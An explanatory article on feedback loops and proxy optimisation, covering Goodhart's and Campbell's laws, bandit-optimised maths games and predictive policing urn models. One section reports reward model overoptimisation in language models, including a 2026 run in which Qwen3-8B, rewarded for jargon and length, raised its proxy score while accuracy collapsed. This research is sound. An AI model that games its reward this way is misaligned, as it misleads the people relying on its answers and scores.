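# Data feedback loops in AI systems that optimise a proxy, and how human interpretation can correct them

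## What is a data feedback loop, and why does the choice of measure matter?

A data feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data later used to train, steer or judge that system. When a bank's software decides who gets a loan, the bank learns about repayment only from the people who got one. When a video site recommends a clip and someone watches it, the site logs an interest that the recommendation may have created. When police forces use predictive software, officers record crime where the software has sent them.

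Most of these systems also optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity such as minutes played, arrests or clicks that stands in for the real goal. The people responsible for them use proxies because goals such as learning, safety or health are hard to measure. A feedback loop built around a good proxy can keep a system working towards its goal, but a loop built around a poor one can make the proxy a less reliable measure and undermine the goal itself.

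### From a thermostat to a maths game

The study of feedback is older than machine learning, and its stock example is the thermostat. Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi (2021), in *Designing Data-Informed Intelligent Systems to Create Positive Impact*, divide this system into five parts. The sensor is a thermometer, and the goal state is the temperature someone sets on the dial. The controller compares the thermometer's reading with that temperature, and the actuator switches the heater on or off. The environment is the room, where the heater, draughts and open windows all affect the next reading.

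This is a closed loop, because the outputs return as inputs. A heater on a timer is an open loop, because it runs from six to eight whatever the temperature. Closing a loop can be useful. If someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer, while the timer still turns it off at eight.

A thermostat works well partly because air temperature is close to what its owner cares about. Lomas and colleagues faced a harder problem with an online game meant to get students practising maths. They wanted students to learn, but the game's logs did not record learning, so they measured how long students chose to play. In this loop, the students were the environment, the log of play was the sensor, and the game's settings, such as its time limits, were the actuator. The controller was an algorithm that sometimes tried new settings and otherwise used the ones that had kept students playing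 longest.

The loop still has all five parts, but the sensor no longer measures the goal. A student may keep playing because a version of the game teaches her something, or because it is too easy for her to lose, and the log records the same minutes either way. A thermostat also stops heating at its set temperature, whereas a target of "as long as possible" gives the controller no point at which to stop.

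### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described what happens to a number under this kind of pressure, and later writers often run them together.

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relation in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping direct limits on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime, because banks that were now free to compete offered far better rates on large deposits, which counted as broad money. Narrow money, which was not the Bank's main guide, continued to behave much as before.

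Goodhart turned the episode into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). He had some evidence for this, having noticed that in most developed countries the definition of money that behaved worst was nearly always the one the central bank had picked as its indicator. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 discussion paper from Australia's central bank, cites a later comparison of countries in which the targeted measure again behaved differently from the rest. Neither observation rules out that central banks happened to pick the measures most exposed to changes in banking.

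Most people now know Goodhart's law from a sentence that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version is less catchy but more precise. He described how a correlation between two quantities breaks down when someone manipulates the first in order to change the second.

In 1976, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, made a broader claim than Goodhart's law. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law does not cover this effect on the processes themselves.

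Campbell's police example shows the difference between distorting a statistic and distorting the process it measures. Some American departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the statistic useless. But the sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found burglars getting lighter sentences in return for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, many of which, he believed, they had not committed. The justice system was then producing wrong results to improve a number. A department whose only problem is late paperwork can fix its statistics, but if it is trading lighter sentences for confessions, more accurate statistics won't correct the process they describe.

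Campbell applied the same reasoning to schools. He argued that achievement tests may be good indicators under normal teaching, but that once scores become the goal, they become poor indicators and distort the teaching. Lomas and colleagues print this passage, along with Campbell's remarks on Soviet nail factories and body counts in Vietnam, but wrongly attribute all of it to Goodhart. Campbell may also have been the first of the two to notice the problem. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that they noticed it independently and that Campbell did so earlier. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and his law is best read as a tendency he had seen in many places but had not measured.

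### Five places where a decision can feed back

Neither law specifies how using a number changes it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classified the ways this happens in automated decisions in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, and checked their scheme against 24 earlier papers.

An automated decision, such as whether to grant a loan, is a chain of steps. The system draws a person from a population. She has real characteristics, θ, such as her ability to repay a loan, which nobody observes directly. The lender observes features x, such as her credit score, and later an outcome y, such as whether she repaid. Both are imperfect proxies for θ. A model f turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x), and a rule turns the prediction into a decision d, typically "yes" when ŷ exceeds a threshold. Engineers can then add the pair (x, y) to the dataset (X, Y) they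 use to retrain the model.

So far this is an open loop. It stays open even if the engineers retrain the system every night, as long as its decisions don't affect the new data. The loop closes when d changes one of the other steps.

Take a woman who sells fruit from a market stall and wants a loan for a van. The model rates her a high risk, so the lender agrees but charges more interest. Higher payments make default likelier, and the prediction has therefore shifted the outcome it was supposed to forecast. Pagan and colleagues call this an outcome feedback loop, and it closes only if the lender goes on to reuse the outcome, for instance in retraining. (The power of a prediction to change what it predicts has a name of its own, performativity.)

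Suppose she misses some payments and her credit score falls. That score is a feature in her next application, so this is a feature feedback loop. The loan may also have changed her ability to repay, which would be an individual feedback loop. The van may have got her to better markets, or the payments may have used up her savings. The lender sees only the score, so it will struggle to tell whether she has become less likely to repay or just has a worse credit record.

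A year later she applies again, and the lender refuses her because of the lower score. The lender will never learn whether she would have repaid, and the next version of the model will train on people whom earlier versions approved. Pagan and colleagues call this the machine learning (ML) model feedback loop. She may also stop applying, and other stallholders who hear about it may do the same. The decision would then have changed who applies, which is a sampling feedback loop. This kind of loop can occur without a formal refusal. For example, people whose accents a voice assistant handles badly tend to stop using it, so it then collects speech mostly from people it already served well.

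An applicant may also deliberately raise her score by opening several credit lines, without becoming any better able to repay. In the notation above, x has changed but θ has not, so x now carries less information about θ. This is Goodhart's law for a single borrower. Campbell's further claim roughly corresponds to θ itself getting worse.

Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop on its own, in a recommender system with two groups of users and one item to recommend. In most runs, group 1 was more interested in the item than group 2.

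| Loop | What the decision changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Group 2 shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 |
| Individual | Real characteristics, θ | Interests polarised, and the gap between the groups grew |
| Feature | Observed features, x | An initial underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
| Outcome | The outcome, y | Predictions settled about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
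| ML model | The training data, (X, Y) | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and much more slowly for group 2 |

The feature loop reduced bias. In that run, both groups were equally interested in the item, but the system initially underestimated group 2's interest by 0.2. Each round of recommendations produced new clicks, which corrected the estimate, and the bias was gone after 50,000 steps. Retraining also helped in the ML model run, where the model began with no useful information. It learned about group 2 only because noise in the features occasionally pushed one of that group's users over the recommendation threshold.

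These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The feature loop corrected the bias because each new click accurately reflected the user's interest. In the outcome loop, the recommendation itself changed how likely a click was, so the new data passed that distortion on to the model. Real lenders and platforms will often have several loops running at once, which Pagan and colleagues did not simulate. The simulation therefore shows that a loop can reduce bias, but not how often this happens.

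It also shows why the usual labels, "positive" and "negative", are misleading. In engineering, a negative loop damps disturbances, as a thermostat does, and a positive loop amplifies them, but people who write about AI often use "negative" to mean harmful. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a loop settles and, if so, whether the result is desirable. Their sampling loop settled, but the result was undesirable because group 2 made up only 8.9% of users.

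### Asking whether 68 degrees is right

A feedback loop can settle exactly on its target and still do harm if the target is wrong. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished single-loop learning, which corrects deviations from a goal or measure, from double-loop learning, which questions the goal or measure itself. Lomas and colleagues explain the distinction with a thermostat. In single-loop learning, the thermostat turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 Celsius). In double-loop learning, it would first check whether 68 is the right setting, given the season and whether anyone is at home, and then set its target.

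A better thermometer does not help decide whether the target temperature is right, because the temperature data do not show that the family is on holiday. Lomas and colleagues conclude that double-loop learning needs people, because no program alone can replace human judgement about whether a goal is right. They base this on their experience with the game and did not test it. Household thermostats with motion sensors already lower their own target in an empty house, but they still need human judgement because motion is itself a proxy. A man asleep in his armchair does not trip the sensor, so somebody has to notice that he is cold.

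Human correction of this kind comes in three forms. In case review, a person checks a system's individual decisions and may override them. For example, a loan officer might approve the stallholder because he knows she missed her payments while in hospital. In contextual interpretation, people use evidence that the metric leaves out to judge what a number means in its setting. The lender's staff might ask whether defaults rose because borrowers became less reliable or because the lender had raised their rates. In community analysis, the people affected by a system assess its data, measures and effects themselves. The stallholders could point to everyone who no longer bothers to apply.

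Case review on its own is single-loop learning. The officer changes one decision, but the score, the threshold and the model stay the same unless someone collects the overrides and asks why there are so many. Campbell had already seen that this harder question may have to come from outsiders. In Texarkana, firms whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to items on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to expose them. The contractors defended themselves by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that one test. In a later trial of the same kind of contract, the Seattle teachers' union acted as the watchdog.

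## Why does optimising a proxy pull it away from the goal?

Lomas and colleagues tried to optimise Battleship Numberline, a maths game in which players bomb ships by estimating numbers on a line. In one version, a player sees a ship on a line from 0 to 100 and types the number that matches its position. In the other, she gets the position of an invisible submarine, say 20, and clicks where she thinks 20 is. A click on 29 hits a submarine that covers a fifth of the line but misses one that covers a tenth. Nobody wins or loses, so players continue until they want to stop.

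The algorithm that chose the game's settings was of a kind known as a multi-armed bandit.

### How a bandit picks a design

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from slot machines. *Multi-Armed bandits*, a set of lecture slides by Jovcic and Tsun, describes a row of K machines, each with its own pattern of random payouts. At each step, a gambler pulls one lever and sees only what that machine pays. She doesn't know the average payouts in advance, so she has to divide her pulls between machines that have paid well and machines she has barely tried.

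In the game, each design is a machine, each new player is a pull, and the payout is how long she plays. One of the simplest strategies, epsilon-greedy, works like this:

1. Give the first players designs at random, and count how many estimates each player makes before quitting.
2. Work out the average for each design.
3. Give nine in ten of the next players the design with the highest average, and give the rest a design at random.
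4. Add the new results to the averages and go back to step 3.

An ordinary A/B test splits players between versions in fixed shares until it ends. A bandit moves players away from low-scoring versions while the experiment is running. This means fewer children get a poor version, as long as the low-scoring versions are the poor ones.

In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) tested this approach in two experiments. In the first, they split 10,832 players among three algorithms, each with six designs to choose from: a ship or a submarine, in three sizes. All three algorithms found designs that kept people playing longer.

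For the second experiment, with 5,849 players, the team added some designs it considered "ridiculously bad", including one with an enormous submarine. Some of these scored best, so most players got them, and people began phoning to report bugs. Lomas and colleagues recalled in 2021 having to explain that the game had no bug and that they were optimising for whatever students played the most.

The team's dashboard showed how each design was scoring but had no screenshots of the designs or links to them, so nobody could tell from the figures that a leading design was absurd. The team also had goals it had never written down, such as making the game look right, and noticed them only when a design violated them. The phone calls prompted the double-loop question of whether play was the right target.

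In the 2021 account, the team says only that people "possibly" played these versions for so long because they were so easy. An earlier study of the same game offers better evidence. Lomas, Patel and colleagues, in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (2013), assigned target sizes at random across 10,478 game sessions. Players hit the largest targets 63% of the time and the smallest 29% of the time, and they made 34% more estimates with the largest. In a second experiment, with about 70,000 players and targets covering up to 40% of the line, people again played longer in almost all cases when the game was easier. The most engaging designs also produced the slowest learning, so three years before the bandit paper came out, the team had published evidence that improving its proxy could work against its goal.

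Even "how long students play" was ambiguous. In the smaller 2013 experiment, players made an average of 17 estimates with submarines and 12 with ships. But they spent longer on ships (73 seconds, compared with 60 on submarines), because typing takes longer than clicking. A bandit would have favoured submarines if it counted estimates and ships if it counted seconds.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

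Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later applied them to language models. Each variant has a simple counterpart in the game.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens when a proxy consists of the goal plus noise. Suppose two designs teach equally well, but one happens to reach classes with a free afternoon. That design will have a higher average score, so the algorithm will select it. The highest-scoring design has usually benefited from luck as well as quality, so its score overstates its value.

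*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds over the usual range no longer holds outside it. In the smaller 2013 experiment, players aimed about as accurately at large targets as at small ones, so their extra estimates were plausibly extra practice. But if a submarine is so big that almost any click hits it, players can keep clicking without estimating anything.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the proxy does not cause the goal. Students who like maths may both play a maths game longer and learn more. Play time would then predict learning, but adding louder explosions to keep a bored student playing would not make her like maths.

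In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. If a teacher gave marks for time spent in the game, students could leave it running while they did something else. The Texarkana contractors did much the same when they taught the answers to test items. Nobody needed to cheat in Battleship Numberline, because the bandit only compared averages. The enormous submarine is mostly an extremal case, and it could win only after someone had added it to the list of designs.

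### Why picking the very best can backfire

The harm also depends on how selective the optimiser is. Write the proxy as

proxy = goal + error.

A design's proxy score is the sum of its true quality and an error, so a design picked for its high score may be good, have a large error, or both.

Suppose there are 1,000 designs, 100 at each level of true value for learning from 1 to 10. The proxy is exactly right for 990 of them. The other ten, one at each level, have quirks that keep students playing for reasons unrelated to learning. Each quirk adds a different amount to the proxy, from 20 to 200 points in steps of 20, assigned at random.

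| Designs kept, ranked by proxy | Average proxy | Average error | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Top 500 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| Top 100 | 20.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Top 10 | 115.5 | 110.0 | 5.5 |

The proxy rises at every step. The goal rises too, until the selection narrows to the ten quirky designs, which are no better on average than ten picked at random. Stopping at the top 100 would have worked well, even though the errors were already there.

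This reversal does not happen with every kind of error. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Gao and colleagues give the expected goal at any proxy score as

expected goal = average goal + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point on the proxy comes from the goal and half from error. The score then overstates the design, but a higher score still means a better design on average.

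### The tail of the error

These two examples differ in the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, errors above four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than errors above two. Under a power law, each doubling of the error's size makes it rarer by the same factor, which might be only four. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an extremely good design.

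*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent mathematical work on how optimising a proxy affects the goal. When the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, further optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation first stops making a difference and then becomes harmful.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) contains the main proofs. In one case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. An exponential error that passes a threshold exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is. Beyond a certain point, stricter selection on the proxy therefore increases the error without improving the goal. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the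 correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the highest proxy scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can be before heavy-tailed errors may start to do damage. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 49% of options. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser when errors are normally distributed, and putting 0.99 into their rough formula for that case gives about one in 50 billion. A high correlation across all the options is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is reliable for the best few, unless one also knows something about the tail of the errors.

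In the table, the errors were unrelated to the goal, so the worst outcome was as good as a random pick. The outcome can be worse if the largest errors fall on bad designs, as probably happened with the enormous submarine. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero.

However, a lighter error tail can sometimes make the goal fall faster than a heavier one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example in which large errors occur mostly when the goal value is low. In this example, any given large error implies an even lower goal value when the tail is lighter. The relationship between the error and the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

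All of these proofs cover particular distributions. Maier and colleagues argue more broadly that harm is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any dimension that the objective leaves out. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, since nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies. Their premise about omitted dimensions is reasonable, but it does not establish how heavy the error's tail is. To measure the error, developers would have to measure the goal, and they use a proxy because they cannot do that. Majka and El-Mhamdi want researchers to study how common heavy tails are in real applications.

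A recommender that changes its users' preferences no longer operates under the conditions in which its developers tested it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this could give the gap between test and live performance a heavy tail, which is a reason to worry about feedback loops in particular. They support this with a very simple simulation of one user and one algorithm, and have no data from a real platform.

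### The same curve in language models

Gao and colleagues had measured the rise and fall in language models before these proofs appeared. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences. Checking it against real people at every step would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and compared the proxy and gold scores throughout optimisation.

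The experiments optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

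R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions). The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β is how quickly that gain wears off. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

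Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage from over-optimisation. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Normally distributed noise alone could not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

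The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiment left out any gap between the preferences people express and what they actually want. But the curve does not seem specific to this set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that do not use a separate reward model, when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements.

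A more recent training run used a much cruder proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none) stayed close to zero.

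The average true reward stayed flat even though accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. At first the model answered 90% of the questions, and its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. By the end it answered only 11%. The average hardly changed because a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero.

Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. The model was instructed to put its answer on the last line, and by the end of training most responses were reaching the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), so the limit may have cut the answer off. They also ran the training only once. Because they had designed the proxy to ignore correctness, the run is closer to the enormous submarine example than to Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the proxy initially tracked the goal fairly well.

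### When optimising a proxy is harmless

Sometimes optimising a proxy does little harm because the optimiser has only a narrow range of options. Both bandit experiments optimised for play, but the first used only six ordinary versions of the game. The version people played longest may not have taught them the most, but even the least useful one had students estimating numbers. That was no longer true once the bad designs were added, even though the metric stayed the same.

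Optimisation can also be harmless, depending on how the errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "benign" for a case in which the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options shrinks towards zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. A falling correlation among top scorers is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that optimisation has started to do harm.

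Where the errors are worse than that, stopping early can still keep most of the benefit, as it did at the top 100 in the table. Combining measures may also help. Lomas and colleagues suggest they could have optimised for accuracy as well as the number of estimates, but add that people would still need to respond quickly to whatever metric they chose.

Developers need some direct measurement of the goal to know when to stop optimising the proxy. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score to compare with the proxy. The game's log recorded only play, but the team might have learned from a short maths quiz, given to one player in a hundred, that the enormous submarine wasn't teaching players anything.

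## How can a system mistake its own attention for facts about the world?

The log in Battleship Numberline was a poor measure of learning, but it covered every player, whichever design she got. Police records have gaps that depend on where officers patrol. An officer who spends her shift on one street can record the drug deals she sees there, but not those on the next street. If software uses her records to plan tomorrow's patrols, the next street may look quiet only because no officer was there.

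*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls a crime that an officer finds on patrol a *discovered* incident, and one that a resident reports, for instance by phoning the police, a *reported* incident. Both go into the same database, but in the paper's model only discovered incidents depend on where the software sends patrols.

### One officer and two areas

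Ensign and colleagues represent the database as an urn of coloured balls, a device that mathematicians call a Pólya urn. Each red ball is a crime recorded in area A, and each black ball is a crime recorded in area B. There is one officer, and each day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to A if the ball was red and to B if it was black.
3. If she finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. If she finds nothing, leave the urn as it is.

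The proportion of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets tomorrow's patrol. Ensign and colleagues want an area with 30% of the crime to get 30% of the patrols, so the urn works if its colours settle in proportion to the two crime rates. They assume that the officer has no prejudices, makes no mistakes and finds crime at the true rate wherever she goes, so any lasting error comes from the starting records and the choice of where to look.

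Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas, so each should get half the patrols. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first crime she finds makes the split two to one, and the area where she found it becomes twice as likely as the other to get the next visit. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so they eventually settle, but they can settle at any split. The final share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final split is equally likely.

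A long history makes the result more predictable but not more accurate. If the database starts with 609 crimes in A and 379 in B, A's final share will usually be within about three points of its initial 61.6%, although the correct share is 50%. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a fair coin every morning would find about as many crimes in each and discover that they were equal.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B. A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run A gets none, whatever mix of balls the urn started with.

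This happens because A's lower crime rate counts twice. Suppose the urn reaches the right answer, with 47.6% red balls. The officer now visits A slightly less often than B, and she also finds crime on a slightly smaller share of her visits there. Only 45.2% of the new balls are red, so A's share drifts down. She then visits A even less, and the percentage of new balls that are red falls further.

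The proof describes the long-run limit, which the system approaches very slowly when the rates are this close. Starting from 100 balls of each colour and ignoring chance, it would take about 2.9 million days, or nearly 8,000 years, for B to get even two-thirds of the patrols. Discarding old records speeds this up a great deal, because each new record then has fewer old ones to outweigh. Real forecasting systems usually do this by training on a recent window of data.

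### How residents' calls anchor the estimate

Residents' calls change the result. Suppose that each reported incident has weight w and each discovered incident has weight 1 − w, and that residents also report crime at the true rate. Reports now arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. If the crime rates in A and B are a and b, the quadratic that Ensign and colleagues derive for A's final share of patrols, x, becomes

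(1 − w)(b − a)x² − (b − a + 2aw)x + aw = 0.

With equal weights and rates of 10% and 11%, this reduces to x² − 22x + 10 = 0. One solution is 21.5, which cannot be a share. The other is 11 − √111, or 0.464, so A gets 46.4% of the patrols when it should get 47.6%. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight on reported incidents | A's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
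| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |

The reports stabilise the system because they come from outside the loop. People in A keep phoning however rarely the officer visits, and their calls stop A's share from falling to zero. If the two areas have equal crime rates, giving the reports any weight above zero eventually produces an equal split. If the rates differ, some error remains unless the system ignores discovered incidents altogether. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast is most useful when the rates differ.

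### Drug crime in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took their real-world numbers from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who in 2016 examined PredPol, a commercial forecasting program used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. PredPol borrows its method from earthquake science. It divides a city into small squares and gives each one a forecast rate of crime,

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

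where μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of past crimes there. Each crime raises the forecast for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. The constant θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime and compared its forecasts with an estimate from public-health surveys of where drug users lived. The American Mathematical Society explains that people across the city were about equally likely to use drugs, but some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest. The Markup (2021) reported that the forecasts would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac also simulated officers discovering more crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts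 moved away from the true pattern of drug use and kept returning to the same places.

PredPol said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Other critics of the study said that the real program learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were crime reports too. Crime reports can also reflect where police look. Drug possession seldom has a victim who calls the police, so a report of it will usually describe something an officer found.

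Ensign and colleagues modelled the urn on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime and a third chosen at random. The urn started with one ball for each incident the police had recorded, which gave the areas 609, 379 and 7 balls. Their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The random area had an estimated 64% as much drug use as the area with the most records, but only about 1% as many records.

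Based on drug use, the busiest area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second busiest. When the system used only discovered incidents, that area ended up with 100% over 1,000 simulated days. It also received every patrol when paired with a randomly chosen area, though its fair share was 61.0%. When Ensign and colleagues added reported incidents at equal weight, the result was much closer but still wrong. For the first pair, their quadratic equation gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%.

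The 100% figure comes from the urn model. The researchers also ran 300 simulations of a year with a version of PredPol that retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the right share, but they did not all converge on one area.

### Discarding records from places that get more visits

To fix this, Ensign and colleagues propose that when the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, a crime found in A has a 10% chance of entering the database, and a crime found in B has a 90% chance.

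If the officer visits A on 900 of 1,000 days and B on the other 100, then at rates of 10% and 11% she finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. The repair keeps about 9 of the 90 records from A and 9.9 of the 11 from B, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. When A's share of patrols is x, the expected number of new balls each day is x(1 − x)a for red and (1 − x)xb for black, so the split of patrols cancels out of the ratio between them.

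However, the repair throws away more than 80 of the 101 records. Survey statisticians solve the same problem with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which keeps every response but gives less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. A police force could weight its records the same way. Either method changes only the data that go into the software, so a force could apply it to a commercial program without seeing the code. Reported incidents don't need this filter, since they don't depend on patrols.

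In the Oakland simulations, the urn model with filtered inputs settled at about the right share. PredPol's forecasts, with the same filter, fluctuated around that share.

The filter still needs some records to work with. In the basic urn, every area keeps at least one ball, so it always has some chance of a visit. But a department that sends patrols only to its 20 highest-scoring squares may never visit the others, and no weighting can recover crimes that nobody had a chance to find. Sending a few patrols to random squares would help.

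The repair corrects for where officers looked, but not for what they recorded there. If officers in A make an arrest for behaviour that would earn a warning in B, the repaired urn will converge accurately on the ratio of arrests. Because arrests are only a proxy for crime, that ratio can still differ from the ratio of crime even when the sampling is unbiased.

Residents' reports have the same weakness. Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crime data for Bogotá, then removed crimes according to how often victims in each district go to the police. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the forecasts placed fewer hotspots in districts where people reported less, whatever the real crime rate. The simulation had no patrols or feedback, so the error came entirely from the reports. Using residents'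 reports prevents runaway feedback, but the forecast still depends on how often people call the police. Ensign and colleagues accept that their repair might stop working once reports and discoveries no longer track crime.

### What happened on patrol in Los Angeles

The main field experiment, which predates the urn model, ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. It was a randomised trial of the algorithm behind PredPol. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately made a map for a shift, marking 20 squares that were each 150 metres across. A random draw decided which map the officers would get. The two maps looked alike, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds.

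In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues estimated that patrols based on the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4%. The estimate for the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, two of the researchers, wrote in a later paper that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better, so CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime programmes, overstates the result when it calls the difference significant. Mohler and Brantingham also founded PredPol with others, and three of their co-authors on the trial sat on its board of advisers.

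The trial was not designed to test for feedback, but some of its figures are relevant. In one division, 97% of the algorithm's squares were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. A runaway feedback loop could explain this persistence, but so could streets where burglary is always common.

Another comparison points away from a runaway loop. In the same division, 4.7% of crimes occurred inside the algorithm's squares on days when officers followed the analyst's map, and 3.9% did when they followed the algorithm's. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if patrols deter burglars. A visit in the urn can only add to an area's count, but a patrol that prevents a burglary the victim would have reported lowers the count, and fewer officers go there after the next forecast. The loop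 then damps itself, and could even make a dangerous street look safe for as long as the patrols continue.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the trial's arrest records to compare the analysts' days with the algorithm's. The proportions of Black, Latino and White arrestees did not differ significantly, and total arrests in the three divisions were no higher on the algorithm's days. Inside the marked squares, however, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's, after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days. The algorithm's squares also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were no higher there.

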